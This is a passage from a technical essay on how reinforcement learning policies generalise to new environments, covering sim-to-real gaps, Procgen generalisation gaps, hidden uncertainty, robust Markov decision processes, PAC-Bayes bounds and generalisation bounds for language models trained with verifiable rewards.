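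One reason simulated tests can mispredict real performance is that different faults can produce the same motion. For example, a motor at half strength moves a block the same way as a full-strength motor moves a block of twice the mass, so a recording of the motion can't be used to tell them apart. The two faults need different corrections once the robot picks up a load. If the real machine has loose gears and the simulator doesn't model them, fitting the simulator to recordings will assign their effect to some other parameter, such as friction, and the measured range for that parameter will be precise but wrong.

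Widening every training range to be safe tends to make policies overcautious. A more practical approach is to measure what one can, extend the range to allow for wear and measurement error, and then test some of the extremes on the hardware. *Beyond Domain Randomization* tested one such extreme by making a real legged robot walk with a 15 kg load.

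## Generalisation and why supervised learning theory does not cover it

Engineers can test a robot on hardware under a few extreme conditions, but it will also meet conditions that nobody tested. Predicting how it will perform in them requires a theory of how learned behaviour generalises to new cases. Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, has such a theory, but only part of it applies to reinforcement learning policies.

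### Families of environments and the gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual definitions. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of environments that share the same actions and differ in a context $c$. The context may be a list of physical parameters, or the number from which a game generates a level. It can affect the dynamics, the rewards, the observations and the starting state, and it stays fixed throughout an episode. The agent trains on one set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and then faces another, $C_{\text{test}}$, without further learning. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, the generalisation gap is

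$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{train}}}\bigl[J(\pi, c)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{test}}}\bigl[J(\pi, c)\bigr].$$

A robustness test fits this definition. The perturbations are the test contexts, and the nominal environment is a training set with a single member.

Generalisation depends heavily on whether new contexts come from the training distribution. Suppose an agent trains on 50 cart-poles with pole lengths drawn at random between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. A new pole of 1.03 metres comes from the same distribution, while a pole of 2 metres lies outside it. Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, tests agents within the training distribution. Agents usually train on 200 levels and then play new levels from the same generator. Moving an agent from a simulator to a real robot takes it outside the training distribution.

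A small gap can simply mean that the agent is bad everywhere, as Kirk and colleagues point out, since a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured the returns of random play on the same levels as those of PPO agents. These are the results for the game Heist:

| Policy | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
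|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| PPO, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| PPO, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The gap more than doubled between the two PPO rows, but the return on new levels hardly changed and never beat random play. All of the growth came from better play on the training levels. (The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the number of steps is not the only difference.)

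### Visited, reachable and unreachable states

New situations can also arise inside a single environment. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the states of an environment by how the agent could get there from its usual start:

- On-policy states are those the trained policy visits with more than some small probability.
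- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would visit but this one doesn't.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the environment that no policy can get to from the usual start.

They call good performance in off-policy states interpolation and good performance in unreachable states extrapolation, whereas Packer and colleagues used these words for ranges of physical parameters. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table could do well in off-policy states without generalising, if it visited all of them during training. It could not visit unreachable states, so only good performance there rules out this explanation.

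Witty and colleagues trained a variant of DQN on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They built a copy of the game in which they could change how the game started. When they filled in a single segment before the game began, the agent's reward fell to about a tenth, even though it started slightly closer to finishing the level. With up to four segments filled in, or with the player starting in a random place, the agent mostly stood still. Agents trained directly on these versions earned 77 and 90 per cent of the original agent's reward, so the versions weren't too hard to learn.

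*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) found the same fragility in simulated racing drones. Policies trained on a single track flew it well, but with an extra gate on the path it already flew, the drone cleared the gate and then crashed. It had apparently learned one sequence of observations instead of how to fly through gates.

This classification covers unfamiliar states but not altered physics, such as a longer pole, which Witty and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

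### Which parts of the theory carry over

Supervised theory assumes that $n$ training examples come independently from one fixed distribution and that new examples come from it too. A simple version of its main result extends Hoeffding's inequality. If training picks one of $N$ possible predictors, each scored between 0 and 1, then with 95 per cent confidence the gap between training score and true average score is at most

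$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

for every one of them, including the one that training picks.

Reinforcement learning appears to break the assumptions of supervised learning theory because an agent's data depend on its policy. A classifier's predictions don't change the photographs it is trained on, but an agent that learns to turn left sees only what is on the left. In Korkmaz's general definition of a learning algorithm, both the policy and the state at each step depend on everything observed so far. Witty and colleagues note that holding back some of the recorded steps for testing doesn't help, because it ignores how the agent came to collect those steps. Steps within an episode are also correlated, since each state follows from the last, so 500 steps carry far less information than 500 independent examples.

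Counting whole environments as the examples answers both objections. An experimenter can draw 200 levels at random before training starts, and the draw doesn't depend on anything the agent later does. A policy's score on a level is its expected return there, however correlated the steps are. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a bound of this kind, with a finer measure of the policies' flexibility in place of the count $N$.

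Counting environments as examples makes $n$ small. An agent that takes 25 million steps on 200 levels has only 200 examples. For one policy fixed in advance ($N = 1$), the formula gives a margin of about 0.10. But training picks the policy from all those the network can represent. With 600,000 weights of 32 bits each, $N$ is $2^{19{,}200{,}000}$ and the margin is 182, which is vacuous on a scale from 0 to 1. A margin of 0.10 would take 665 million levels. Counting predictors is a crude method in supervised learning too, where a million photographs would still give a margin of 2.6 for a network of this size. The vacuous result therefore doesn't mean that environments are the wrong thing to count.

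For an agent trained in one nominal simulator, $n$ is 1, so the margin is 1.36 even for a policy fixed in advance. This is vacuous even before accounting for the size of the network. Training in more simulators can reduce the margin if we can specify the distribution they come from, but taking more steps in the same simulator can't.

Compounding errors are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for 100 steps, but has a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step and earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. On average it loses about 5 of its 100 rewards, whereas a classifier with the same error rate on 100 photographs loses only 0.1. Scoring whole episodes keeps the bound valid, since the return already includes the lost rewards. But the bounds that improve on counting usually assume that a small change in the network's weights changes its score only a little, and compounding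 undermines that assumption. Song and colleagues could not guarantee that it holds for simulated robots. Even for linear controllers, they found that bounds from supervised learning predicted the gap poorly. Adding layers made the gap smaller but several of the bounds larger.

The last objection has no general answer. A changed environment may not resemble the training ones, in which case the assumption of a single distribution is false. For example, if a cart-pole's motor is wired backwards, every push goes the wrong way, and a policy without memory cannot learn to reverse its pushes from any amount of data from correctly wired carts. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove guarantees from the contextual structure alone, though they don't prove this. They conclude that any guarantee needs further assumptions about how the environments are related. Supervised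 learning has the same difficulty when its test examples come from a different distribution. Its theory therefore extends to new environments from the training distribution, though often with uselessly wide margins, but not to perturbations outside that distribution, which most robustness tests study.

### Hidden uncertainty

Even within one distribution, training for the highest return can produce the wrong kind of policy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that a limited set of training environments makes a task partially observable, even if the agent can see the full state.

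Suppose an agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it is right. The picture determines the label, so nothing is hidden, and the agent can learn to label the training pictures correctly on its first guess. It then sees a new picture whose label, given the training data, is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The picture has only one correct label, but the agent doesn't know whether it is in an environment where that label is A or one where it is B.

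If it always guesses A, it finishes after one guess in 60 per cent of cases and never finishes in the other 40 per cent, so the average number of guesses is infinite. A policy without memory can avoid this only by mixing its guesses. If it guesses A with probability $x$ each time, it needs $1/x$ guesses on average when the label is A and $1/(1-x)$ when it is B, which comes to

$$\frac{0.6}{x} + \frac{0.4}{1-x}.$$

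This is smallest when $x/(1-x) = \sqrt{0.6/0.4}$, so $x$ is about 0.55. A policy with memory can rule out a label it has already tried.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always A | Infinite |
| A with probability 0.6, B with 0.4 | 2 |
| A with probability 0.55, B with 0.45 | 1.98 |
| A first, then B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 |

(Ghosh and colleagues count only the wrong guesses, which makes each figure lower by one.)

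With a single guess, as in ordinary classification, always choosing A would be best. Other strategies are better here because the agent gets several tries and sees the result of each. A standard algorithm won't find them, because they bring no benefit on the training pictures. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures of clothing, and on new pictures it kept repeating its first wrong answer. An agent that worked by elimination did equally well on the training pictures and much better on new ones.

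The general version treats each episode as taking place in an environment drawn at random from all those consistent with the training data, and the agent is not told which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. If the environments are drawn with the right probabilities, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return at test time.

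The best policy without memory can then be one that always takes an action that is best in none of the environments. Suppose an agent has three actions. The first always gives a reward of 0. The second gives 1 in one environment and −2 in another, and the third does the reverse. If both environments are equally likely, the second and third actions each give an average reward of −0.5, so a policy without memory should always take the first. An agent with memory could instead try one of the risky actions once, learn which environment it is in, and get a reward of 1 at every later step. Memory could also help on a cart-pole of unknown length, since the pole's first movements give some information about its length.

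Keshari's results on the game Miner are consistent with the argument, but incomplete training probably explains much of them. PPO agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is less than the 1.17 from random play. A policy that always takes the most probable action can repeat a failing move forever, like the agent that always guesses A. But the gaps that Keshari reports imply that the networks also scored only about 1.2 on the training levels when they acted this way, compared with about 7.5 when they sampled. Uncertainty about new levels can't explain a failure on familiar ones. Sampling doesn't always help, either. In another game, Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher on new levels, by 25.8 to 22.9. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of randomness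 can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be in each state.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises differences between them, and combines them. It scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than the untrained network's, and LEEP avoided this. Four policies are a crude approximation of the full set of environments consistent with the data, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge.

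### Learning from the scoreboard

Hidden uncertainty concerns what an agent can't know from its training data. An agent can also rely on features that predict success only in training, which Song and colleagues call observational overfitting.

In one experiment, an agent learned to play Sonic the Hedgehog on 47 levels, with rewards for moving to the right. An analysis of which pixels affected its actions pointed to the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised average rewards on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gain is fairly clear, but both agents remained far below their training score.

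The system used earlier to study sensor noise shows why training doesn't remove such habits. Its distance from the target, $x$, grows by 5 per cent a step, and the policy removes a tenth of what it reads. Suppose that a moving background also displays $x$ in the training level, and that the policy gives weight $\alpha$ to the true reading and $1 - \alpha$ to the background. Every value of $\alpha$ gives identical behaviour and identical returns in training. In a new level, where the background moves the other way and displays $-x$, the system follows

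$$x_{t+1} = (1.15 - 0.2\,\alpha)\,x_t.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the distance still shrinks by 5 per cent a step, but with any $\alpha$ below 0.75 it grows without limit. These policies all have the same training return, so the outcome depends on which one the learning algorithm happens to reach.

The choice of network seems to affect generalisation. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Nearly all scored a perfect 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. In these tests, wider and deeper networks often generalised better, contrary to the usual advice to prefer small networks. In the Amidar tests, however, halving the size of some layers helped. Neither result supports a general rule about network size.

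### Exploration and variety

An agent may also do badly in a new environment because it never learned about states that it didn't need in training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrated this in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a goal from one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, then tested it from a different corner. The agent stored its values in a table instead of a neural network, so a poor internal representation couldn't be the cause.

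They compared two ways of exploring. One takes a random action with a fixed probability. The other adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried in a state:

$$Q(s, a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s, a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both methods quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably took the best route as well, while the other did worse and varied much more between runs.

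Jiang and colleagues then built a deep version, EDE, which favours actions whose value several copies of the network disagree about. On Procgen, its median score was almost three times that of the method it builds on. Some of that gain may come from faster learning on the training levels, because the comparison used scores on new levels, not the gap between training and new-level scores.

*Explore-Go* (2024) adds that this explanation applies mainly to states the agent could have reached in training, such as the new corner of the grid. Exploration may still help in states it could not have reached. In the Amidar tests, an agent that began each training episode with 50 random moves earned nearly twice as much as the original agent in every test with unreachable states. Varied experience perhaps stops a network from relying on details that happen to be constant in training, such as which segments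 are empty at the start.

Generalisation also depends on how the agent learns from the experience it has collected. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to copy an agent's policy. A group of these copies, trained on varied data from the same training environments, generalised significantly better than the original agent. Since the copies were trained without additional environments, part of the original agent's generalisation gap came from how it had learned rather than from a lack of environments.

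*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents trained on many related environments often perform worse in each one than an agent trained only in that environment. If a policy's inputs don't identify the current environment, its actions have to be a compromise between what works in each.

### When similar environments are not enough

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that similarity between environments does not always make generalisation easy. They consider episodes of $H$ steps whose total reward is at most 1. By their version of the simulation lemma, if neither the reward nor the transition probabilities at any step differ by more than $\xi$ between two environments, the value of any policy differs by at most $2\xi H$. So a policy that is good in one environment is good in all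 of them when $\xi$ is far below $1/H$.

The trouble starts when the differences are about $1/H$, which is still only 0.001 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Malik and colleagues construct a family of environments with these properties:

- All the environments have the same states, actions and dynamics, and their rewards differ by about $1/H$ at each step.
- A simple algorithm can quickly find an optimal linear policy for any one of them.
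- A single policy is optimal from the starting state in every one of them.

Finding a policy that does well on average across the family can still take exponentially many trials in $H$. The environments form a tree in which each action leads to a new branch. With two actions and 50 steps there are $2^{50}$ paths, about $10^{15}$, and the small differences in reward are enough to make the path that works everywhere hard to find. The same holds when the rewards are identical and the dynamics differ slightly, which is closer to a robustness test.

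Learning becomes manageable if the shared policy is close to optimal from every state and not just from the start, at least when all the environments have the same deterministic dynamics. The algorithm that Malik and colleagues give for this case draws

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

environments at each step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ the permitted loss and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. For 50 steps, two actions, a loss of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 2 million. That is a large number, but it grows with the square of $H$ (apart from a logarithm) and not exponentially.

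The negative result concerns how hard it is to find a good policy in the worst case. It shows that small differences per step, even together with a shared optimal policy, don't guarantee that learning will generalise efficiently. It doesn't show that an already trained policy will fail, or that ordinary tasks resemble the tree.

Less contrived tasks can be much easier. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) applied deep reinforcement learning to ten families of classical planning problems. In six families the agents learned nearly perfect general policies without special adjustments. In three others they failed, either because the type of network couldn't express the required policy or because the best solution to each problem conflicted with a single rule for solving them all. The researchers could identify these causes because planning has a precise logical language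 for describing the states, the actions and the class of problems to which a policy should generalise. Nobody has such a description for a robot that works from camera images on unfamiliar floors.

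## The guarantees that exist and what they assume

Several theories give guarantees about changed conditions or new data, but each restricts what may change. Some limit the set of possible dynamics, some require new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and some require the physics to vary smoothly. Even a correct theorem can give a useless number for a trained network.

### Robust Markov decision processes

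The oldest of these theories goes back to the 1970s. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule $P$ with a set of rules $\mathcal{P}$ and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Bigr].$$

One can solve this efficiently if the set is rectangular, meaning that an adversary may choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, without restricting its choices elsewhere. The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

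$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \Bigl[R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s')\Bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the permitted probabilities for action $a$ in state $s$. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting guess shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ each time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds make it a hundred times smaller.

Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* why this works for a fixed policy. The adversary faces its own decision process, in which its actions are the transition probabilities it picks in each state. Rectangularity lets it pick these independently in each state, just as an ordinary agent can choose its action in one state regardless of its action in another.

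Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof uses a network of states in which only the starting state gives a reward. The adversary does the most damage by keeping the agent away from that state for as long as possible, so it looks for a tour that visits every other state once before returning. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that approximating the worst-case value is also NP-hard. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), non-rectangular sets have no Bellman equation whose error shrinks with each iteration.

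### When one parameter governs every state

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable but often misrepresents the physics. Suppose a robot has to brake at the foot of a ramp and then slide a crate across the floor. More friction makes it easier to brake but harder to slide the crate. Let $p$ be the friction, from 0 (low) to 1 (high), and suppose the robot brakes successfully with probability $0.90 + 0.09p$ and delivers the crate with probability $0.99 - 0.09p$.

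| Friction | Braking | Sliding the crate | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery in both states | 90% | 99% | 89.1% |
| High grip in both states | 99% | 90% | 89.1% |
| Worst choice in each state separately | 90% | 90% | 81% |

If the whole floor has the same friction, the robot completes at least 89.1 per cent of rounds. A rectangular set lets the adversary make the floor slippery for braking and high-grip for the crate, which lowers the guarantee to 81 per cent. The guaranteed chance of completing ten rounds in a row then falls from 32 per cent to 12 per cent.

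The rectangular figure is still a valid lower bound, because the larger set includes every real floor. But maximising it can select a worse policy. The robust method would choose a cautious policy that completes 85 per cent of rounds at any friction over the original policy, whose rectangular figure is 81 per cent, even though the original does better on every real floor. Grand-Clément's notes contain a similar case, in which a single parameter governs two states and its worst-case value is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. *Robust Markov Decision Process* argues more generally that rectangular sets are very conservative when transitions depend on common underlying factors. Mass, gravity and motor strength are such factors.

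Rectangularity is more reasonable when conditions really do vary from place to place, as on a floor with wet patches. There are also compromises. An $s$-rectangular set ties together the actions within a state but not the states, and the best policy may then have to randomise. An $r$-rectangular set builds all the transition probabilities from $r$ shared distributions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \phi_i(s, a)\, w_i(s').$$

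The weights $\phi_i$ are known, and the adversary picks each distribution $w_i$ once for all states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two for problems where only some states share factors. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses narrower sets defined by physical parameters, and suggests that its guarantees would need an extra term for the distance to the nearest rectangular set.

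The theory can also hide the benefit of memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent presses one of two buttons at every other step. One button leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the best it can do in the worst case is toss a coin every time, for a return of about 24.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If it remembers the result of its first press, its return is about 49.3. The usual theorem that an agent needs no memory requires the set to include every rule between the two possible button assignments. Under one of these added rules, each button leads to the rewarding state half the time, so memory is useless and every policy has a return of about 24.9. Adding these rules therefore roughly halves the guarantee, even though no real machine need behave like them.

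### What the robust value is worth for a network

The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to the set. Engineers often estimate the dynamics from data and include in the set all dynamics within some distance of the estimate. If the set contains the true dynamics with probability 95 per cent, the robust policy achieves at least its guaranteed return with at least that probability. With less data, the set must be larger to keep the same probability, which lowers the guaranteed return.

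Exact solutions also need a list of states. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proves that for rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, a standard algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the problem when the discount factor is fixed. For $s$-rectangular sets, the known bound on running time is much weaker. The size of the problem includes the number of states, and the simulated Ant would have $2^{111}$ states, more than $10^{33}$, even if each of its 111 readings could take only two values. Deep methods such as M2TD3 use the same max-min objective but approximate both the values and the adversary with neural networks, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the policies they produce.

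### Robustness as regularisation

Solving a minimisation problem in every state takes a lot of computation, but for some uncertainty sets the solution has a simple formula. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that this solution amounts to a regulariser, a penalty added to the training objective.

Uncertain rewards are the easiest case. Suppose the true rewards of the actions in a state differ from the assumed ones by a vector $d$ of length at most $\alpha$, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. The most harmful $d$ points in the opposite direction to the policy's action probabilities, so

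$$\min_{\lVert d \rVert \le \alpha} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[R(s, a) + d(a)\bigr] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s, a) - \alpha\, \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert.$$

The Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability. If the two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.5$, always taking the better one guarantees 0.50, while choosing between them with equal probability guarantees 0.60, because the agent is less exposed to having misjudged either action.

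Derman and colleagues show that regularised decision processes in general are robust decision processes with uncertain rewards. SAC's bonus for random actions is a regulariser, so one can read it as protection against misjudged rewards. Misjudged rewards are a different problem from a heavier robot or a faulty sensor, and they don't arise on the cart-pole, where the reward is exactly 1 at every step.

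Uncertain transitions add a penalty that depends on the value function. If the transition probabilities in a state can change by at most $\beta$ in norm, the same argument gives a penalty of $\gamma \beta\, \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) \rVert\, \lVert V \rVert$, where $V$ lists the values of all states. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the extended version, states that the robust value of a policy exactly equals its regularised value. This equality applies to uncertainty sets that do not require probabilities to add up to 1, which can make the robust value very pessimistic. For example, if every state has the same nonzero value, no valid change in the transition probabilities can lower the return, but the penalty is still positive.

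An algorithm runs faster when it adds the penalty instead of searching for the worst case. The guarantee still assumes rectangular sets, and someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Other results address whether a policy's score on recorded data predicts its score on new data from the same, unchanged environment. A bound that counts all the networks training could have picked is vacuous, as the previous section showed. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") penalize only how far training moved from a starting guess.

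The researcher fixes a probability distribution $\mu$ over policies, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution $\rho$, the posterior. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give the general form. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}[L(\theta)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}[\hat{L}(\theta)] + \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \mu) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(\kappa, m)\right).$$

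Here $\theta$ denotes a policy's weights, $L$ is the policy's expected loss, $\hat{L}$ is its average loss on $m$ examples, and $\kappa$ is a positive number fixed in advance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \mu)$ measures how much $\rho$ differs from $\mu$, and $\Psi$ accounts for chance variation in the data.

For independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, $\Psi$ is at most $\kappa^2/(8m)$. With the best $\kappa$, the penalty becomes

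$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \mu) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If the prior spreads its weight equally over $N$ networks and training picks one, the divergence is $\ln N$ and the bound reduces to the counting bound. The divergence is much smaller when training ends close to a well-chosen prior. However, the guarantee covers the average over policies drawn from $\rho$, not any single network.

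### The bound of Zitouni and colleagues

The steps of an episode depend on each other, so Zitouni and colleagues use a version of $\Psi$ for Markov chains. For $T$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the average value of the policies is at least their average return on the data minus

$$R_{\max} \sqrt{\frac{g\,\tau_{\min}}{T}\left(\ln\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\delta} + \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\Vert\, \mu)\right)},$$

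where $g = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots + \gamma^{2(H-1)}$. The factor $\tau_{\min}$ measures the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the system takes to forget where it started. Slow forgetting means that successive steps carry little new information. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning grew with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, or 100 million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The number of episodes needed here grows only with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

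With 100 episodes of 500 steps, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 90 per cent confidence, the largest possible return is about 99 and the penalties are:

| Mixing time $\tau_{\min}$ | Divergence 0 | Divergence 10 | Divergence 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 100 | 12 | 25 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 80 | 227 |

(By its definition, $\tau_{\min}$ can't be smaller than 4.) The last entry is vacuous. The others range from very informative to nearly useless.

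A simpler alternative is to treat each whole episode as one example. The episodes are independent, so the standard PAC-Bayes bound applies and doesn't require the mixing time. Judging from the two formulas, the new bound is tighter only if $\tau_{\min}$ is below about $(1+\gamma)/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is 100 here.

Zitouni and colleagues also built an algorithm, PB-SAC, that raises the bound during training. It is ordinary SAC with a normal distribution over the policy network's weights, centred on the current policy. Every 20,000 steps it collects 100 fresh episodes, uses some to adjust the distribution's centre and width, and computes the certificate on the rest. Its returns were comparable to those of plain SAC on the half-cheetah, Ant, hopper and two-legged walker. The certified return rose along with the measured return and became informative within 100,000 steps on the half-cheetah.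 The gap between the two widened when performance fluctuated. Zitouni and colleagues plot the certificates but do not tabulate the gaps.

The certificates depend on the accuracy of the mixing time estimate, which PB-SAC derives from how quickly rewards stop correlating over time. An overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate makes it tighter than is justified. To guard against underestimates, the algorithm checks the rewards against features of the state and keeps the largest estimate so far. The estimate can still be too low, because rewards can settle well before the rest of the state does. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator, the mixing time can be infinite, because two runs from different starting states may never reach exactly the same state.

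The proof also has a weak point, because its constants do not seem to account for how the method weights episodes. The method judges many policies on episodes that a single policy recorded, and it weights each episode by how likely the judged policy was to produce it. Changing one step therefore changes the weight of the whole episode, including the weight on rewards earned before that step. This problem does not arise if each policy is judged on its own episodes.

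Above all, the certificate covers only new episodes with the same dynamics, sensors and starting positions as the episodes that supplied the data. A half-cheetah with a certified return of 80 on its training floor could get a return of zero on ice without contradicting the theorem. Drawing a new friction for every episode and counting it as part of the state would not extend the certificate to other floors. The state would depend on the initial friction for the whole episode, so the mixing time would be infinite. The bound that treats whole episodes as examples still works in that case, for floors drawn from the same distribution.

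### Language models with checkable answers

The most informative numbers so far come from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a prompt and a program checks the answer, for example by running unit tests on its code. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a bound for such models from $m$ training prompts with $n$ sampled answers each. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the expected accuracy on new prompts is at least the measured accuracy minus

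$$\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right) \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

$C$ is the number of bits needed to store the update, which is the difference between the trained model and the base model. The prior gives an update of $C$ bits a probability of roughly $2^{-C}$, so the divergence is roughly $C$ bits. The first bracket accounts for randomness in which prompts were drawn and which answers the model sampled.

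With 10,000 prompts, 16 samples each and 95 per cent confidence, the first bracket is 1.25. For an update of 100 bits, the terms in the numerator are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7, which add up to 82.2. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064, and multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.080, or 8 percentage points.

| Size of the update | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 8 |
| 1,000 bits | 24 |
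| 10,000 bits | 74 |
| 1 million bits | 736 |

A penalty of 736 points is vacuous, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100. The limit for a model with perfect measured accuracy is about 18,400 bits, or 2.3 kilobytes. Taking more samples per prompt helps little, because even infinitely many would lower the 8 points only to 6.4.

Zhu and colleagues therefore had to make the update tiny. They first trained a teacher model with no limit on the size of its update, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the final student, not on how it was trained, so a large teacher update does not loosen the bound. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy.

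With a base model of 4 billion parameters, the bounds were within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They were 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's accuracy, which proves that the students learned something that carries over to new prompts. Each dataset had more than 400,000 prompts. For three of the four tasks, the update accounted for 7 to 8 points of the penalty, which corresponds to an update of about 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. Without the imitation step, the bounds were 15 per cent lower on average.

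The method needs a good base model and a great many independent prompts. With the 200 training levels of a Procgen game, even a 100-bit update would lower the guarantee by 57 points, and few game-playing networks start from a model that such a small update could turn into a good player. The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts, so the guarantee would not strictly hold if the model's earlier training included some of the same public questions.

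The bound requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It also applies to agents that act over several turns, such as the database agent, if the environment responds according to fixed rules or fixed probabilities. Zhu and colleagues say it does not cover environments that change between training and use, such as live software tools. For prompts from a different distribution, they offer a bound based on labelled examples of those prompts, which amounts to testing the model on them.

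### Smooth variation with context

A guarantee for untested physics needs some link between the old physics and the new. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume that the dynamics and rewards vary smoothly with the context, such as the length of a pole, and that the agent can observe their derivatives. They train in one context $c_0$ and predict what would happen in a nearby context $c$ by extending the dynamics along a straight line:

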